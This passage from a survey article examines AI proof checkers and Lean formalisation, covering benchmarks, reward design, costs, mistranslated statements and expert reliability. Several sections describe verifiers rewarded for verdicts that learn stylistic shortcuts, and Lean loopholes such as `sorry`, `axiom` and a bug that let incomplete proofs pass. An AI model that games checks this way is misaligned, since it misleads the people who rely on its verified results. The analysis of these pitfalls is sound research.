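Training can reduce these blind spots, but a checker rewarded only for correct verdicts may learn shortcuts. *Scaling Generative Verifiers* gives an example from the Open Proof Corpus. A small classifier that received only a numerical summary of each problem and proof judged 75.3% of the test proofs correctly, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Subject and layout helped to predict the verdict, because the models in that collection often got geometry wrong and the models that wrote the best proofs tended to separate sections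 with three hyphens.

In the same study, researchers trained Qwen3-30B with a reward for correct verdicts. Among the competition proofs it accepted, the share that were sound rose from 23% to 54%. The researchers then tested the model on numerical problems, where half the solutions had the right answer. After training, it accepted 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%, and about 10% of those with wrong answers, down from about 44%. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%.

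The model had become much stricter but not clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some right answers may have come from bad reasoning, so part of the strictness may have been justified. The researchers' explanation is that training taught the model to notice poor style, such as missing justifications, more than to follow the mathematics.

### Training for the right reason

To discourage DeepSeekMath-V2's checker from inventing flaws, Shao and colleagues made a second model's rating of its criticisms part of the reward. The initial reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the score experts gave a training proof (0, 0.5 or 1) and s′ is the score the checker predicted. The new reward multiplies this by the second model's rating. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a case, and the checker gives it 0.5 but reports an imaginary sign error instead. The initial reward would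 be 1, but the new reward would be 0 if the second model rated the criticism 0.

The second model's ratings rose after this change, but the reward included those ratings, so the checker may partly have learned what that model rates highly. Kong and colleagues tested the rewards more directly by training the same model with each kind and scoring only its verdicts. The table shows the effect of each addition to their training, with two untrained competitors for comparison.

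| Checker | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B before this training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With added sound proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight pessimistic runs | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
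| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |

Rewarding the reasons raised the catch rate by 4.8 points. The checker also accepted slightly more of the sound proofs, so it did not simply become stricter. The set is so small, however, that 4.8 points is only two or three proofs.

The balance of the training data mattered more. Kong and colleagues had chosen difficult proofs for annotation, and most of these were flawed, so the checker learned to reject too many proofs. They corrected this by adding about 1,200 sound proofs to the training data. They had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, then kept the repaired proofs that strong models approved. This raised the acceptance of sound proofs by 24.6 points and lowered the catch rate by only 2.8.

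Even in a single run, the finished checker had a Balanced F1 of 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5-xhigh. However, it had the advantage of training on proofs of problems from the same benchmark suite, so it might do less well on unfamiliar problems. It may also have learned to accept some errors, because the strong models could have overlooked them when approving repaired proofs.

DeepSeekMath-V2's training had a similar weakness. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced expert labels with automatic ones. Their checker examined each new proof many times, and other model runs then judged whether each reported problem was real. A proof received a low score only if enough confirmed reports supported that score, and full marks if no run found a legitimate problem. Requiring confirmation protects against false alarms, unlike plain pessimistic aggregation. A proof with an error that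 every run missed would still enter the training data labelled "correct", although the researchers' spot checks found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

### Looking things up and searching for counterexamples

A web search might supply a definition that the model doesn't know, which more training or more runs cannot do. In the First Proof tests, the checker could search the web and had to check the conditions of each cited result one by one, reporting an error if it could not confirm any one of them. This is roughly what a careful referee does with an unfamiliar theorem, and it is meant to catch invented citations and theorems used where their conditions don't hold. The checker could also look for counterexamples by any method it chose.

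It is unclear how much these instructions help, because the plain checker and the rewriting method both received them. The difference between 54% and 66% is the effect of rewriting, not of web search. The absolute catch rates may also be somewhat too high, because the instructions' example of a well-described error is essentially the mistake in the First Proof solution about invariant measures. In both, the proof cites a result that holds only for almost every x but needs it for every x.

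Dang and colleagues search for counterexamples more systematically. When a proof stalls or looks plausible but unverified, their system extracts the claims that the argument depends on. For each claim, a fresh copy of the model tries to prove it without seeing the surrounding proof, and another copy tries to disprove it. In the IMO example above, one copy would try to prove that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, and the other that S can contain elements of both signs. If the second succeeded, the system would pass that result to the next round of proof writing, where the model could abandon the faulty idea.

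With this system, Claude Opus 4.6's score on 30 hard olympiad problems rose from 23.8% to 85.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 15.2% to 66.7%. An automatic grader assigned these scores, which measure how well the models wrote proofs rather than how many errors they found in other proofs. The lower scores came from single calls to the models, without the system's repeated attempts and feedback, so only part of the gain can come from testing claims and their opposites.

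None of these comparisons measures what a checker gains from running code. Code should help most with errors that take recalculation to find, such as a wrong derivative or an identity that fails for small numbers. It would do little to catch a misused definition from a specialised paper.

### Costs

Rewriting costs about nine or ten times as much as a plain check with the same model. The table gives Barkallah and colleagues' totals for GPT-5.4 mini and the resulting price per run on one solution or paper.

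| Material | Runs in total | Plain check | With rewriting | Plain, per run | Rewriting, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad solutions | 1,600 | $30 | $264 | $0.02 | $0.17 |
| Research papers | 800 | $76 | $772 | $0.09 | $0.97 |

For olympiad solutions, about half the cost of a run with rewriting goes on producing the rewrite and comparing it with the original, before the model has checked any mathematics. Eight plain runs cost slightly less than one such run. Repeated plain runs are therefore the cheaper way to catch as many errors as possible in a short solution, though they produce more false flags. On the First Proof solutions, extra plain runs found almost nothing new, so the money would be better spent on rewriting.

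The progressive check can be cheaper than plain repetition. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write and revise proofs for the six problems of the 2025 IMO, using either progressive checks or repeated plain checks to decide when to stop. With up to twelve plain checks per proof, the model scored 17 points out of 42 and used the equivalent of 1.31 million output tokens (word fragments, by which developers charge). With progressive checks, it scored 22 points and used the equivalent of 985,000. This was a small test, with only one attempt at six problems.

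DeepSeekMath-V2 checked each candidate proof 64 times and stopped when a proof passed every check or after 16 rounds of revision. Dang and colleagues estimate that writing and checking proofs this way could cost up to $3,000 per problem, compared with about $9 for their own system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a finished research paper, even eight runs with rewriting by GPT-5.4 mini cost less than $8, so the expert time needed to sort through the flags will usually cost more.

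## Translating proofs into Lean

All the checking procedures above end with a model's judgment. Translating a proof into Lean replaces part of that judgment with a mechanical check. Lean's core program, the kernel, verifies whether the formal conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, but it cannot compare the code with the paper. Someone still has to judge whether the definitions and the statement mean what the author intended, which assumptions the code adds, and whether the formal proof follows the written one.

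### How a model writes a formal proof

The model first has to state the claim in Lean. The false claim from the opening example, that every continuous function on the open interval (0,1) is bounded, could look like this:

```
theorem bounded (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Ioo (0:ℝ) 1)) :
    ∃ M, ∀ x ∈ Set.Ioo (0:ℝ) 1, |f x| ≤ M
```

`Set.Ioo` is Lean's name for an open interval. To follow the written proof, the code would have to use the extreme value theorem from mathlib, Lean's community library. That version requires a proof that the set is compact, which for real numbers means closed and bounded. No such proof exists for (0,1), because it is not closed, so an error that is easy to overlook on paper stops the code from compiling. If the model writes `Icc`, the closed interval, instead of `Ioo` in both places, the code compiles but proves a different claim.

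The model writes code, runs Lean, reads the error messages and revises the code until Lean accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that this loop tests only whether the code proves the formal statement. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding another argument.

They therefore distinguish two tasks. In the easier one, the theorem is already stated correctly in Lean, and the model may use the written proof as a guide but can prove the theorem in any way that works. In the harder one, the model has to translate the definitions, statements and arguments of a whole text without changing their meaning. Success at the easier task shows that the theorem is true, but only success at the harder one could show that the written proof is sound.

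One of their examples is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because the product equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. When they asked ChatGPT-6 to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An author who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that Lean had verified the written proof.

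### What acceptance by Lean guarantees

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe the kernel's guarantee narrowly: a given piece of code proves a given formal statement. Even this depends on how someone runs the check, because Lean offers several ways around a full proof:

- The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean issues a warning, but later code can use the statement as a proven fact.
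- An `axiom` line adds any claim as an assumption, including the theorem itself.
- The command `native_decide` makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and bugs in the compiler have led to proofs of false statements.

Before version 4.20.0, a bug in the search command `apply?` also let some incomplete proofs through without the usual warning. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. A user can guard against most of these problems by listing the axioms a proof uses, or by running comparator, a checking tool that allows only a conservative set of axioms.

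The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, the kind that could let Lean accept a false statement. The post argues that Lean code is still an important signal despite such bugs, but that it doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct, and that readers should run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it.

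According to the same post, nobody had systematically run these tests on OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The post also confirms that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

One safeguard is to settle the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended "challenge files", which contain the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. A model then can't replace the statement with an easier one without anyone noticing. Rute also warned that the statement could be a mistranslation, so a person still has to read it.

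A mathematician who only wants to know what a theorem means can skip the proofs, since the kernel has checked them, and read just the statement and the definitions it depends on, which can be much shorter than the proof. Yanahama and Sannai (2026) built a tool, Lean Atlas, that picks out the parts of a project that can affect the meaning of chosen theorems. It cut the number of items to review by 94% to 99% on average in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but by only 27% in a project made up largely of definitions. Research that introduces many new concepts will therefore leave more for a specialist to read.

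### Statements that changed in translation

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test theorem-proving models. Including later versions and copies, the audit covered 13 collections and about 10,000 problems. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with mechanical proof of a serious fault, such as a counterexample. The collections overlap, so the totals count some problems several times and can't be used to calculate an error rate.

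Many of the warnings come from Lean's conventions. Division in Lean has to return a value for every pair of numbers, and by convention 2/0 is 0. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0. A textbook can let the reader infer that a denominator is not zero, but in Lean the same formula still has a value when the denominator is zero, and that value may be misleading.

Another common fault is a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy. One problem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, involved the smallest period N of an object W. The code required that no number below N be a period of W, but its definition always made 0 a period. No W could meet this requirement, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion.

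Even auditors can find it hard to tell how much a change matters. One of their examples is an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V, it asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", and the auditors say the theorem needs it. But any complement of the null space will do for U, and with the axiom of choice, which mathlib uses, every subspace has a complement in any dimension. The Lean version is therefore more general than the book's theorem and also true.

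People discover some mistranslations only when a proof is suspiciously easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an example from Problem 124 in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The formal version was weaker than the one Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it.

### Asking models to compare the two versions

The auditors also tested whether models could find such mismatches. They collected 92 problems with known faults, mostly from community reports and corrected versions. A model received the problem in words, the Lean statement and a description of one kind of error, and had to judge whether that error was present. Checking each problem for all six kinds of error required 552 judgements.

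GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors with a precision of 24%. Together with its accuracy of 54.6%, these figures imply that about 84 of the 552 judgements concerned a real error. The model found about 77 of them but also wrongly flagged roughly 240 other cases, about half of those with no such error. Flagging everything would have given a precision of about 15%. The model could serve as a first screen, but an expert would have to discard about three out of four flags.

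The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines catch rate and precision and is 1 for a perfect checker.

| Kind of error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Missing or extra condition | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Wrong quantifier or index | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Wrong type of number or object | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Fault in the original problem | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Claim misrepresented in Lean | 0.18 | 0.15 |

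The models were best at finding explicit differences between the two versions, such as a condition that appears in the text but not in the Lean code. They were worst at finding errors that require working out what the code means as a whole, such as assumptions that contradict each other. This resembles the 2023 forecast about syntax and meaning, except that the difficulty is in the translation rather than the proof.

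The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because F1, like precision, depends on how common each error is. Suppose a model finds every error of a certain kind and wrongly flags half of the other problems. If 30 of the 92 problems contain the error, its F1 is 0.66. If only 5 do, its F1 is 0.19, although the model is no worse at recognising the error.

### Using Lean to locate an error

Even a faithful statement of the theorem isn't enough to find the faulty step in a written proof. If the proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c leaves both steps unchecked. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, try to solve this by using Lean on small pieces of the argument and ignoring its verdict where the translation looks unreliable. Their system works as follows:

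1. A model splits the proof into small moves and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one.
2. It rates how suspicious each move is, then selects the earliest suspicious one and a few before it.
3. It turns each selected move into an explicit claim. For a proof by cases, the claim might be that the cases cover every possibility.
4. It writes the claim in Lean and scores how faithful the translation is. (Purely numerical claims go to SymPy, a program for algebra and arithmetic.)
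5. If the score is high enough, it tries to prove the claim or, when the move looked wrong, to disprove it.

A disproof counts as evidence of an error. If the attempt runs out of time or the translation is poor, the result is "inconclusive". This is more cautious than the labelling method of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, in which failed Lean code could make a sound step look wrong. Finally, the model combines the evidence and either identifies the first wrong step or labels the proof correct.

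The faithfulness score is √(P × C) × H. P measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, C measures how well it preserves the conclusion, and H is an overall rating that covers faults such as a reversed implication. Each lies between 0 and 1. If a translation drops one of two assumptions (P = 0.5), keeps the conclusion exactly (C = 1) and has an overall rating of 0.6, its score is √(0.5 × 1) × 0.6, or about 0.42. A model assigns these ratings, so the safeguard depends on the kind of judgement that GPT-5.2 made poorly in the audit, although the claims being judged here are much smaller.

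Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed one. The table shows how often each version gave exactly the right answer, which was either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
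| No filter for unfaithful translations | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Small moves reviewed in words only | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Original steps, not split into moves | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Plain check of the whole proof | 72.3% | 53.7% |

For GPT-5.4, reviewing a proof in small steps in natural language was barely better than a plain check. Adding filtered formal evidence to that review gained eight percentage points, or 28 proofs. Unfiltered formal evidence did not help and may have hurt slightly. The much smaller Qwen model gained mostly from splitting the proof into steps, and formal evidence added only about 3 points.

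On 200 university-level problems, the full system with GPT-5.4 scored 84.5%, compared with 75.0% for a plain check. The score rose from 87.5% to 100% in linear algebra but stayed at 80% in convex optimisation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its mistakes may be easier to locate than those of current models.

### OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but they object that the code doesn't verify OpenAI's written proof, because the formal proof uses a different argument in places. They do not say that the written proof is wrong.

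Their first example is Lemma 8.6, about functions F that are periodic in two directions. The lemma inverts an operator N, which adds fixed multiples of F's two first derivatives. According to the paper, bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough to bound the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m. The closest result in the Lean code needs bounds up to order m + 5, so the lemma as written is stronger than anything the cited code proves.

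The written argument is short enough to check by hand. It splits F into waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. Three factors determine the size of each wave's contribution:

- inverting N multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)
- taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ
- the bounds on F make the wave itself no larger than a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.

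The product is a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³, and in two dimensions these terms have a finite sum. The lemma's estimate therefore holds, given the paper's earlier bound on the inverse of N. The Lean code needs one more derivative because it uses terms with a fourth power instead. This mismatch between the code and the paper doesn't reveal a mistake in the paper.

The second example is harder to settle this way. To show that two solutions must be the same, the paper bounds an integral involving their difference, w. The paper's bound depends on the size of w in a region, but the bound in Lean also depends on the size of w's gradient there.

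The proofs also differ. The paper cites a theorem about Riesz transforms, which are operators that help to recover the pressure of a fluid from its velocity. The Lean proof instead combines an easier fact about the same operators with another inequality. That the kernel accepts the Lean proof is therefore no evidence that the paper applies the cited theorem correctly.

Bastounis and colleagues also gave both passages to GPT-6 Astra Ultra, which described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They had told it which lemma or bound to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show that a model would find such differences unprompted. Two examples also don't show how common such differences are.

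OpenAI described its code as formalising "the results presented in" its papers. Whether the mismatches matter, and how much, depends on what a reader wants from the paper. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up needs a correct main statement, correct definitions and a valid formal proof, but the intermediate lemmas can differ from the paper's. Someone who wants to learn the method, or to use Lemma 8.6 in another proof, relies on text that the kernel has not checked.

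Mistranslation matters more when a project aims to translate whole books. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how thousands of model agents at Meta translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one book for which the project had reported translating 56% of the target statements. McCarthy could not find a translated statement without a fatal error. This is one reader's assessment of one book, but it suggests that models can approve translations that a specialist would reject at once.

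### A theorem about faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts with a list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in n and x₁, …, xₖ. For a polynomial pₑ on the list, let nₑ be the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and let rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1). They then consider a textbook containing the remark that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

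The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, there is no nₑ, because every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets nₑ = 0 and rₑ = 1, and Lean accepts the identity even though nₑ is undefined in the text.

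By the theorem, if k ≥ 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial on the list whether nₑ exists. This remains true even if the algorithm is given answers to the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. The proof uses the known result that for any program, there is a polynomial for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. So nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input, and deciding that is harder than the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to construct versions of the problem at every finite level of a standard scale of difficulty.

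The theorem applies to a translator that always either gives a faithful translation or correctly states that none is possible. It does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell whether nₑ exists", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would have to do this. A translator could also make the existence of nₑ an explicit assumption and report that the author hasn't justified it. That changes the literal claim, but it is roughly what a referee would do and is the useful response for finding errors.

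The limit also applies to any other mechanical method of reading proofs, whether or not it uses Lean. It concerns the worst case over an infinite family of texts, most of which nobody would write, so audits are needed to measure how often models mistranslate ordinary papers.

### DeepMind's translations of published papers

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, released in December 2026, is a very large public collection of mathematics and computer science papers that a model has translated into Lean, with the original statements shown beside the code. The project's website labels it experimental. Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, and none of them uses `sorry`. People still need to check that the Lean statements are faithful to the originals, that the code states major cited theorems correctly, and that the model's remarks on the papers are right.

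The middle item matters because a formal proof can assume a cited theorem without proving it. If the model misquotes the theorem, every later step can be valid and the conclusion can still be false, as with the smuggled premises in First Proof.

Press reports give different sizes for the collection. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports about 28,000 papers and nearly 240,000 Lean files, all translated by Gemini 4. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, by the Czech contributor miho, reports 25,031 papers, 90% of them from 2021 to 2026. 新智元 also reports that 1,109 entries are marked as having a refuted key result, about 4% of the collection by either count.

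DeepMind warns that these marks do not prove that the papers contain errors. When the model can't prove a statement, it sometimes looks for a counterexample and has Lean check it. A valid counterexample refutes the Lean statement, which may differ from what the author wrote. miho lists other possible causes, such as a condition the model overlooked or an out-of-date version of the paper. The entries are also labelled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", and the second label means that nobody has asked the authors yet.

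新智元 describes one of the more convincing objections, which concerns a paper on Bayesian learning. Parts of the paper assume that a loss function, which measures error, reaches its smallest value. The counterexample is a curve that falls towards zero forever without reaching it. The model added the missing condition and proved the corrected results, and DeepMind's notes treat the fault as repairable. The proof about the circle in Kong and colleagues' study had the same kind of gap.

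miho describes two objections to papers that had passed peer review. One paper, in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics*, states that certain averages approach 1. The model gave a case in which their real part stays at one half, then proposed a repair, but it also raised other problems that it could not fix. The other paper, from the 2026 proceedings of ICALP, a computer science conference, adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful. According to the model, the new rule already follows from the old ones, which would undermine three of the paper's claims.

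A specialist can test objections like these without reading much code, by trying the counterexample on the printed statement. The 1,109 marks could therefore give a good estimate of precision if enough authors reply. The lesser remarks are less useful for finding errors, because about three-quarters of the papers have them. An author learns least about the written proof from an entry with no objection, since the model may have proved the same theorem by another argument, as it did with the badly factored polynomial.

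## Combining a model's report with expert checking

An expert can often confirm a reported error within minutes, but if the model reports no errors, the expert still has to read the whole proof. Such a report is useful to the extent that it makes the proof more likely to be correct.

### The arithmetic of a clean report

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the shift. Let p be the share of proofs of a given kind that are sound, s the share of sound proofs that the checker accepts, and c its catch rate. Then:

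- the chance that a proof with a clean report is sound is ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))
- the chance that a rejected proof is flawed is (1 − p)c / ((1 − p)c + p(1 − s)).

Kong and colleagues measured s = 0.789 and c = 0.733 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting on university-level proofs. The table shows the results these values give for four values of p.

| Sound proofs in the batch | Proof with a clean report is sound | Rejected proof is flawed |
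|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 97% |
| 50% | 75% | 78% |
| 90% | 96% | 28% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 3% |

A clean report multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by s/(1 − c), or about 3, whatever the starting odds. Even odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. Odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, which raises the probability from 90% to 96%, so most of the confidence in this second case comes from before the model's report. A second clean report from the same model multiplies the odds by less than 3, because repeated runs tend to miss the same errors.

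Suppose 90 out of 100 proofs are sound. GPT-5.5 would reject about 26 proofs, of which 7 are flawed, and pass about 74, of which 3 are flawed. Suppose also that an expert needs a day to read a proof and an hour to assess a rejection. Assessing all the rejections would take about 26 hours and find at most seven flawed proofs, at just under four hours each. Finding the other three would mean reading the 74 proofs that passed, which is about 25 days per flawed proof.

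A rejected proof may still be flawed even if the expert finds that every complaint about it is mistaken, because the model may have been right to reject it but for the wrong reason. The scores that Kong and colleagues published are consistent with up to half of GPT-5.5's correct rejections being made for poor reasons. If half were, the expert would dismiss every complaint against 19 sound proofs and three or four flawed ones. About 16% of these proofs would be flawed, compared with 10% of the original batch.

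Claude Opus 4.8 is a more lenient checker. At its measured rates, if 90% of the proofs are sound, 54% of those it rejects would be flawed, but a clean report would raise the chance that a proof is sound only from 90% to 93%.

### Rates that may not carry over

These figures are only as accurate as the three inputs, and p is often the hardest to know. Abouzaid and colleagues report that editors judged 17 of the 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions. Princeton's Momus, one of the four systems, met this standard on one problem out of ten, after technical faults disrupted its run. ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, met it on six out of nine. Although the problems were the same, if GPT-5.5's rates held for both systems, a Momus solution with a clean report would have a 25% chance of being sound, and a ProofCouncil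 solution would have an 86% chance.

The checker's rates also depend on which proofs it checks. On the 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues held out to test their own checker, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the correct proofs and rejected 80.0% of the flawed ones. At those rates, if 90% of proofs are correct (p = 0.9), only 19% of rejected proofs would be flawed, down from 28%. The benchmark consists of model-written proofs that are hard to judge, so the rates could be quite different for ordinary student proofs or journal submissions.

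A checker is also more likely to raise a false objection in a longer proof. If it wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will object to at least one step in about 63% of sound proofs with 100 steps. The overall verdict on a long paper therefore carries little information, and an expert should weigh each objection separately.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a narrower field, a public contest to prove formulas for constants such as π. The contest drew 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs. Three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, graded the proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed, and matched the experts' grade 66.2% of the time. The researchers then gave the models summaries of each submission's proof and code, with a list of conflicts between the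 two. The share of verdicts in which a model called a proof correct but the experts disagreed fell from 7.1% to 4.9%. But the models were also too strict more often, and agreement with the experts fell to 63.3%.

The summaries helped more with the code that accompanied the proofs, raising the models' agreement with the experts from 54.2% to 63.3%. Always giving the most common grade would also have produced 54.2% agreement, so the models did no better than that without the summaries.

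High agreement with experts in one setting is weak evidence of a checker's reliability in another. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, mentions a grader that agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs, but notes that the grader had a reference proof to consult. One of the researchers tested the benchmark's own checker, which has no reference proof, by reading ten proofs it had accepted, and found all ten correct. That is encouraging, but if only 74% of the proofs it accepts were correct, all ten in such a sample would still be correct about one time in twenty.

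### How reliable experts are

All of these rates depend on the experts' verdicts being correct. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges agreed on 90.4% of the competition proofs that both had graded, which suggests that each was wrong about 5% of the time. Acceptance by a judge with that error rate multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by 0.95/0.05, or 19, compared with 3 for a clean report from GPT-5.5. This comparison somewhat overstates the experts' advantage, because the competition proofs were easier and the judges' true error rate may be above 5%.

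Mathematicians can disagree about whether even a short proof is valid. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research-active mathematicians, none of them specialists in number theory, to think aloud while judging number theory arguments. Four of the arguments were short attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Inglis and Alcock report in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* that the eight were unanimous on only two of these four. One mathematician dissented on another and two on the remaining one, so three of the 32 verdicts went against the majority.

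Weber's participants used examples and informal reasoning as well as logic to check proofs, and their approach depended on whether a student or a mathematician had supposedly written the argument. Checking was also slow. Each participant had up to 45 minutes for four longer arguments at the level of an advanced undergraduate course, and five of the eight had time for only two.

In 2012, Inglis and Alcock compared the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students. The students spent a larger share of their time on the surface features of an argument, much as Frieder and colleagues expected models to do. The mathematicians looked back and forth more between neighbouring lines. The researchers took this as a sign that the mathematicians were working out *warrants*, the unstated reasons that let one line follow from another. A reader has to notice that a step needs a warrant, infer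 which one the author had in mind, and decide whether it is valid.

Even so, the mathematicians in that study sometimes disagreed about short proofs. In a larger study, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians about a single argument in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but largely agreed that typical proofs were valid.

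Some of this disagreement is probably about how much a proof may leave out, as were most of GPT-5.5's false alarms. Experts might well disagree about some of the omissions that the benchmark counts as harmless. When a model flags an omission like this, the author can usually add the missing sentence faster than anyone can settle whether the proof needed it.

### Whether model-written proofs are harder to check

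Experts learned to read proofs that people wrote. *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg, 2025) argues that proofs by models are harder to check, and that human checking therefore can't give them the standing of ordinary proofs.

Tanswell and Berg begin with a puzzle from Wittgenstein and Kripke, that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Kripke's "quus" agrees with addition until the total passes some number larger than anyone has yet used. A model trained on finitely many examples could have picked up a deviant concept of this kind, and its output would look right until the first case where the two concepts differ. A model's good record therefore gives only probable support for its output. Tanswell and Berg compare this to the Miller–Rabin test, which can establish that a number is prime with as high a probability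 as one wants but can't prove it. People also learn from finitely many examples, but Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such deviations are rare and easily corrected.

One remedy is for a mathematician to check the proof. Tanswell and Berg borrow a distinction from the writer Cory Doctorow. In a "centaur" arrangement, a machine assists a person who does the thinking. In a "reverse centaur", the machine does the thinking and the person watches for mistakes, which people do badly when mistakes are rare. Mathematicians also rely on habits that suit human authors, such as asking whether the overall idea is plausible and trusting a competent colleague with the routine parts. A model can go wrong in the routine parts too, and it imitates the style of careful writing whether or not the content is sound. Tanswell and Berg add that better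 models could make the problem worse, because people find it harder to stay vigilant when errors are rarer.

Several mathematicians have described hard-to-spot errors in proofs written by models. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reports Tao's remark that these flawed proofs often look perfect, and that their errors are subtle until found and then "really stupid". In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid recalls that the answers in First Proof's first round were hard to check. They contained mistakes that someone who understood the words would seem unlikely to make. The same article describes crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations.

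The referees' reports on First Proof's second batch are the best available test of Tanswell and Berg's argument, and some of them support it. One solution used an invented definition of its problem's central concept and cited a paper that predates the concept's general definition, which no specialist would do. One referee judged another solution essentially flawless but found its technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line. Other solutions were clumsily written rather than misleadingly polished. One was so pedantic that referees lost the train of thought, and another never defined a word it used throughout.

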